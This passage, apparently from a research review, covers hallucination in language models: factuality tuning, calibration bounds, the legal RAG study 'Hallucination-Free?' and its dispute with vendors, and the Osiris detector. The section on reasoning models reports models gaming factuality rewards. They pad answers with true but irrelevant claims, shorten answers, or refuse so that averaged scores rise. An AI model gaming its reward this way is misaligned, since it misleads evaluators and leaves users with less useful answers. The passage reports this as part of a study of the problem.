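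Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* (2024) that fine-tuning can also make a model less factual, for two reasons. Human-written example answers often contain facts the model never learned, and imitating them teaches it to make unsupported claims. Reward models also tend to give higher scores to long, detailed answers, which leave more room for error.

A pilot study with Llama-2-7B shows the first cause. The model's biographies had a FactScore of 39.1% when it wrote unaided and 55.4% when it could look up documents first. But a model trained to imitate the document-aided biographies scored 35.7%, below the 37.9% of a model trained to imitate its own unaided ones. With DPO, training the model to prefer the document-aided biographies to its own lowered the score to 23.5%, while ranking its own biographies by FactScore, as Tian and colleagues had done, raised it to 41.6%. This study used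 different biography subjects and a different checking model from the earlier paper, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

The second cause appeared in a 70-billion-parameter model, where ordinary DPO for helpfulness raised the number of false claims per biography from 26.8 to 35.0. FLAME sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For those that do, the model imitates its own answers instead of human ones, and DPO includes extra pairs ranked by factuality. This raised the FactScore from 42.3% to 47.9%, and the answers won 51.2% of helpfulness comparisons against the ordinary model's, with GPT-4 as the judge. When DPO used only the factuality pairs, the win rate was 40.8%. Lin and colleagues liken that version to Tian and colleagues' method, which had not been tested on following general instructions.

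### Calibration and the limits of pre-training

A pre-trained model makes false claims even if its training text contains no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues trace this to facts that follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model has to find it in the text. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error rate on such facts is at least roughly

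(share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text) − (miscalibration).

If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a well-calibrated pre-trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts seen once is a standard statistical estimate of how much the text leaves out.

Calibration in this proof concerns whole pieces of text, and compares how much of the training text and how much of the model's own output the model rates above a certain probability. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false claims, but it is badly miscalibrated in this sense because its output looks nothing like the training text. Pre-training pushes a model to match the training text, and so pushes it toward some errors.

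Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the trade-off in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by deliberately making models miscalibrated. They repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, which concentrated probability on well-learned facts. Hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups.

The conflict does not apply to stated confidence, because a chatbot that declines to answer, or says it is only 30% sure, can both have a low expected calibration error and make few false claims. Factuality tuning can also avoid the bound, because DPO no longer rewards the model for matching the training text. Tian and colleagues did not report how their tuning affected calibration.

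Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* in each test question, to stop rewarding guesses after pre-training. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points, so an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns 0.5 points on average, and one with an 80% chance loses 1.

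### Reasoning models and gaming the score

Training that improves reasoning has often made factuality worse. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that 44.7% of the claims in long answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, compared with 55.0% for its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart, the figures were 38.3% and 51.4%. This is probably because the training mostly rewards correct final answers in math and code. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) proposes also rewarding each reasoning step that the evidence supports.

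Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason about facts with online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes new answers throughout training and a program scores them immediately. DPO, by contrast, uses a fixed set of pairs. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *F* are correct, its reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*,

where *R* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. The table gives averages over six tests.

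| Training | Claims correct | Correct claims per answer | Preferred to original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| DPO on fixed pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Accuracy reward only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The judge rated the model with the most accurate and detailed answers lowest. That model had padded its answers with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes said it had few details about him, then listed correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term largely fixed the padding, and the main published model uses it without the detail term.

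Other models have raised their scores by saying less. When the score is an average, leaving out less certain claims improves it. If ten claims each have a 95% chance of being right and ten others have an 80% chance, dropping the second ten raises the expected accuracy from 87.5% to 95%. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) reports that in early runs that rewarded only factual support, answers became sharply shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers added a fixed penalty for very short ones. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) lists further shortcuts for models that write from supplied documents, including copying passages, writing less informative sentences and refusing to answer.

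A reward that adds up the scores of individual claims instead of averaging them removes part of this incentive. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) first trains a model to attach a calibrated confidence to each claim, then gives every correct claim 1 − ε points and every wrong one −ε. A claim is therefore worth making whenever its chance of being right exceeds ε, which is Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule on a different scale. Models can also be taught when to abstain. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer, ask themselves a checking question, and withhold the answer if the two responses disagree. Hallucination rates fell by between 9.7% and 53.3%, while recall fell by only 0.4% to 5.7%.

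Few of these gains have been independently checked. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five later methods, including FLAME and Chen and colleagues' training, but not the original factuality tuning. They could not fully reproduce any of the five. FLAME's factuality gain held up, but the judge preferred its answers in only 37.7% of comparisons, compared with the published 51.2%. When the team used each method to train the same 8-billion-parameter model, the only significant improvements over that model were two results on long answers.

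The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' method used a tenth of the published training steps, so it is weak evidence of what the full training would achieve. It produced the same kind of padding, with true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies. Across the methods that produced long answers, removing such claims lowered measured accuracy by 4 to 15 percentage points. Tian and colleagues had checked for relevance in 2023 and found almost no irrelevant claims in their biographies.

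## Testing for hallucination in systems that retrieve documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model documents to read before it answers, whereas factuality tuning changes which claims the model makes from memory. In the retrieval step, a search program picks the documents that best match the user's question, by shared words or similar meaning. In the generation step, the language model receives the question and those documents and writes an answer. If a user asks when the US Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model on its own relies on what it learned in training, while a RAG system looks up the case in a legal database and passes the details to the model.

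Lawyers had reason to want such a system, because courts had reprimanded several of them for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its research tool. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Manning and five co-authors from Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), which reports that neither company gave clear evidence for them.

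### How the legal study worked

The researchers tested three commercial tools in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search large collections of cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI, like Westlaw a Thomson Reuters product, searches only practice guides written by the company's attorneys. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents. They told it to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate.

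The 202 questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, such as what the four factors of fair use are
- 70 questions whose answers depend on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law
- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case in which a pedestrian stole sunlight from solar panels
- 30 questions of factual recall, such as who wrote a particular opinion

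The team preregistered the questions, meaning they filed them publicly before running the test, so they could not pick questions they already knew the tools would get wrong.

People with legal expertise then graded every answer by hand as correct, incorrect or a refusal. For correct answers, they also rated whether the citations supported the answer. The table shows how these ratings combine, using example answers about whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage.

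| Answer | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct, grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, without a citation | Correct, ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct, misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |

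Under this standard, a single false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, even if the statement hardly matters to the question, but an answer that leaves something out can still count as correct.

The researchers did not limit hallucination to invented cases, because that definition would miss errors like the one Lexis+ AI made when asked for the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It named *Luther v. Locke* and gave a working citation. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion. The search had probably matched the name "Luther", which was also the plaintiff's surname.

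To check the grading, a fourth person independently rated 48 of the answers and agreed with the original result on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when raters always agree, was 0.77. That is substantial agreement, but the grading could still account for differences of a few percentage points between tools.

### What the study found

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
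|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but only Lexis+ AI was also more accurate. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate mainly because it often failed to give a full answer. When it did give one, the answer was wrong or misgrounded about as often as GPT-4's.

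The advantage of retrieval was clearest in factual recall questions, which have a single answer that a database can supply. GPT-4 hallucinated on 17 of these 30 questions and Lexis+ AI on one. On the other 172 questions, the difference between GPT-4 and Westlaw's tool was much smaller, with 70 hallucinations for GPT-4 and 61 for Westlaw. GPT-4 did better than both tools on questions with false premises, even without any documents. It hallucinated on two of these 22 questions, compared with four for Lexis+ AI and five for Westlaw.

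Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which may account for some of the gap between the two.

### Why retrieval did not prevent the errors

The tools listed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and infer what had gone wrong. An error could have more than one cause.

Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% of those from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Documents that did not legally apply, for example because they came from the wrong court or jurisdiction or a later ruling had overturned them, contributed to 38% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Ask Practical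 Law AI and 23% from Westlaw. A search based on similar text can easily miss such differences.

Westlaw's tool more often found relevant documents but misread them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of its hallucinations, compared with 28% for Lexis+ AI. One answer stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

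*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025), which Manning also co-authored, measured the retrieval problem separately. The researchers matched bar exam questions with passages that helped to answer them, chosen by a law student or taken from an answer key. They tested whether search programs could find the right passage among about 860,000. A standard keyword method put it in the top ten results for only 5% of the questions, and a program that compares meanings did so for 7%. On Natural Questions, a collection of everyday search queries, the same programs did so for 40% and 69% of the queries.

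Finding useful passages for bar exam questions is hard because the questions tell stories about particular people, while the passages state general rules in different words. The two scores rose by about six and nine percentage points when a language model first identified the legal issue and suggested possible rules, and its text was added to the search. The scores may understate how well the searches worked, since courts restate the same rule many times and a search could find a useful passage that the researchers had not marked. Better retrieval did not always produce better answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, struggled to apply even the marked passages to the bar exam questions.

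### The dispute with the vendors

Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of *Hallucination-Free?*, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics objected that the two products were not comparable, the legal technology site LawSites reported. Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. The executive who made the "nearly zero" remark had also been talking about the Westlaw tool, and went on to mention made-up case names and statutes, a narrower problem than the study measured.

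The objection was fair, and Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. They ran the same questions on it in late May and added the results. The tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often, so the fairer comparison still did not support the company's claim.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on the questions customers ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study included types of question the company rarely or never sees. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions to find out whether RAG had solved the hallucination problem, and they do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use.

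Unusual questions probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The study included 20 plain questions about well-established legal rules, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated on nine of them. GPT-4 hallucinated on one, and Lexis+ AI on none. Thomson Reuters has not published the data behind its 90% figure, so outsiders cannot compare the two sets of questions.

LexisNexis told LawSites that it had found a much lower hallucination rate in its own analysis and that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination. It also said that an upgrade in late April 2024, after the researchers had tested Lexis+ AI, had addressed many of the problems.

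Although the two sides argued over definitions, by August 2024 they agreed on other points. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) wrote that RAG does not eliminate errors and that lawyers would need to check every answer even if only 1% contained an error. Dahn preferred the word "errors" to "hallucinations" because customers also care when an answer cites a real case that does not fit the question.

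Dahn considered the risk from a wrong citation low because a lawyer who reads the cited case will notice the problem. Magesh and colleagues considered wrong citations potentially more dangerous than invented cases because noticing the problem takes careful reading. The disagreement is about how thoroughly lawyers check. Checking everything uses up some of the time the tools are supposed to save.

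### Tests since 2024

The study describes products that are now more than two years old. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new version of CoCounsel that August. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises caution in applying the results to current tools.

The closest later test is *VLAIR* (2025) by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. It compared ChatGPT, three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it contained nothing incorrect. All four AI products scored within four points of each other overall, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi reports in a press release that its tool was accurate on 80% of the questions and the lawyers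 on 71%. These results suggest progress, but they cannot be compared with the 2024 figures because Vals AI used different questions and scoring.

The test also left out the market leaders. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public. Lexis+ AI had withdrawn from an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks. If vendors can withdraw after an evaluation, the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

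In *U.S. v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with a newer product, Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. According to LLRX, the brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and the attorney had left the checking to staff. The attorney missed the kind of error that Dahn expected lawyers to catch, though one case is not enough to estimate how often the tool fails.

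Some research systems can search more than once while answering a question. In *Legal-R1* (2026), adding retrieval to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, doubled its average score on two collections of legal tasks, from 27.9 to 55.9. A system that could search repeatedly reached 60.3 but processed about twice as much text on one of the collections. These scores measure task performance rather than hallucination.

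### Osiris, a small hallucination detector

Another approach is to have a second model check answers against the retrieved documents. In *Osiris*, Shan, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained an open seven-billion-parameter model to do this, so that companies would not need to pay for a large commercial model or have people read every answer.

The training examples came from MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote subtly wrong answers to some of the questions and explained why the passages did not support them. For other questions, it explained why the original answer was right. For example, the San Francisco Symphony was the right answer to a question about which orchestra had worked with the band behind the song "Creeping Death", Metallica. GPT-4o changed the answer to the Berlin Philharmonic, which the passages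 linked to a different band. The training set had 39,876 examples, about half of them with wrong answers.

The researchers tested the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers in which people marked the hallucinations. Recall is the share of hallucinations that a detector catches, and precision is the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 combines the two.

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
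|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.446 | 0.548 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 0.664 | 0.402 | 0.501 |
| Osiris-7B | 0.938 | 0.366 | 0.527 |

Osiris caught more hallucinations than GPT-4o, but nearly two thirds of its warnings were false alarms. The results imply that for every 100 hallucinations, Osiris catches about 94 and raises about 162 false alarms, while GPT-4o catches 71 and raises about 88. Training also lowered the model's precision. It is hard to tell how selective Osiris is, because a detector that flagged everything would have perfect recall, and Shan and colleagues do not report what precision such a detector would get on this test.

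High recall could still be worth the false alarms where missing an error has serious consequences and people can review the warnings. Osiris is also faster, at about 142 tokens per second on a single processor, compared with a published figure of 97 for GPT-4o. But it was trained on material from Wikipedia, and Shan and colleagues report that it struggles with questions that need specialist knowledge.

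Legal research would pose a further problem, because Osiris checks only whether the supplied documents support an answer. If a search returned an overruled case and the answer described it faithfully, Osiris would have no basis for flagging the answer, but Magesh and colleagues would count it as a hallucination.
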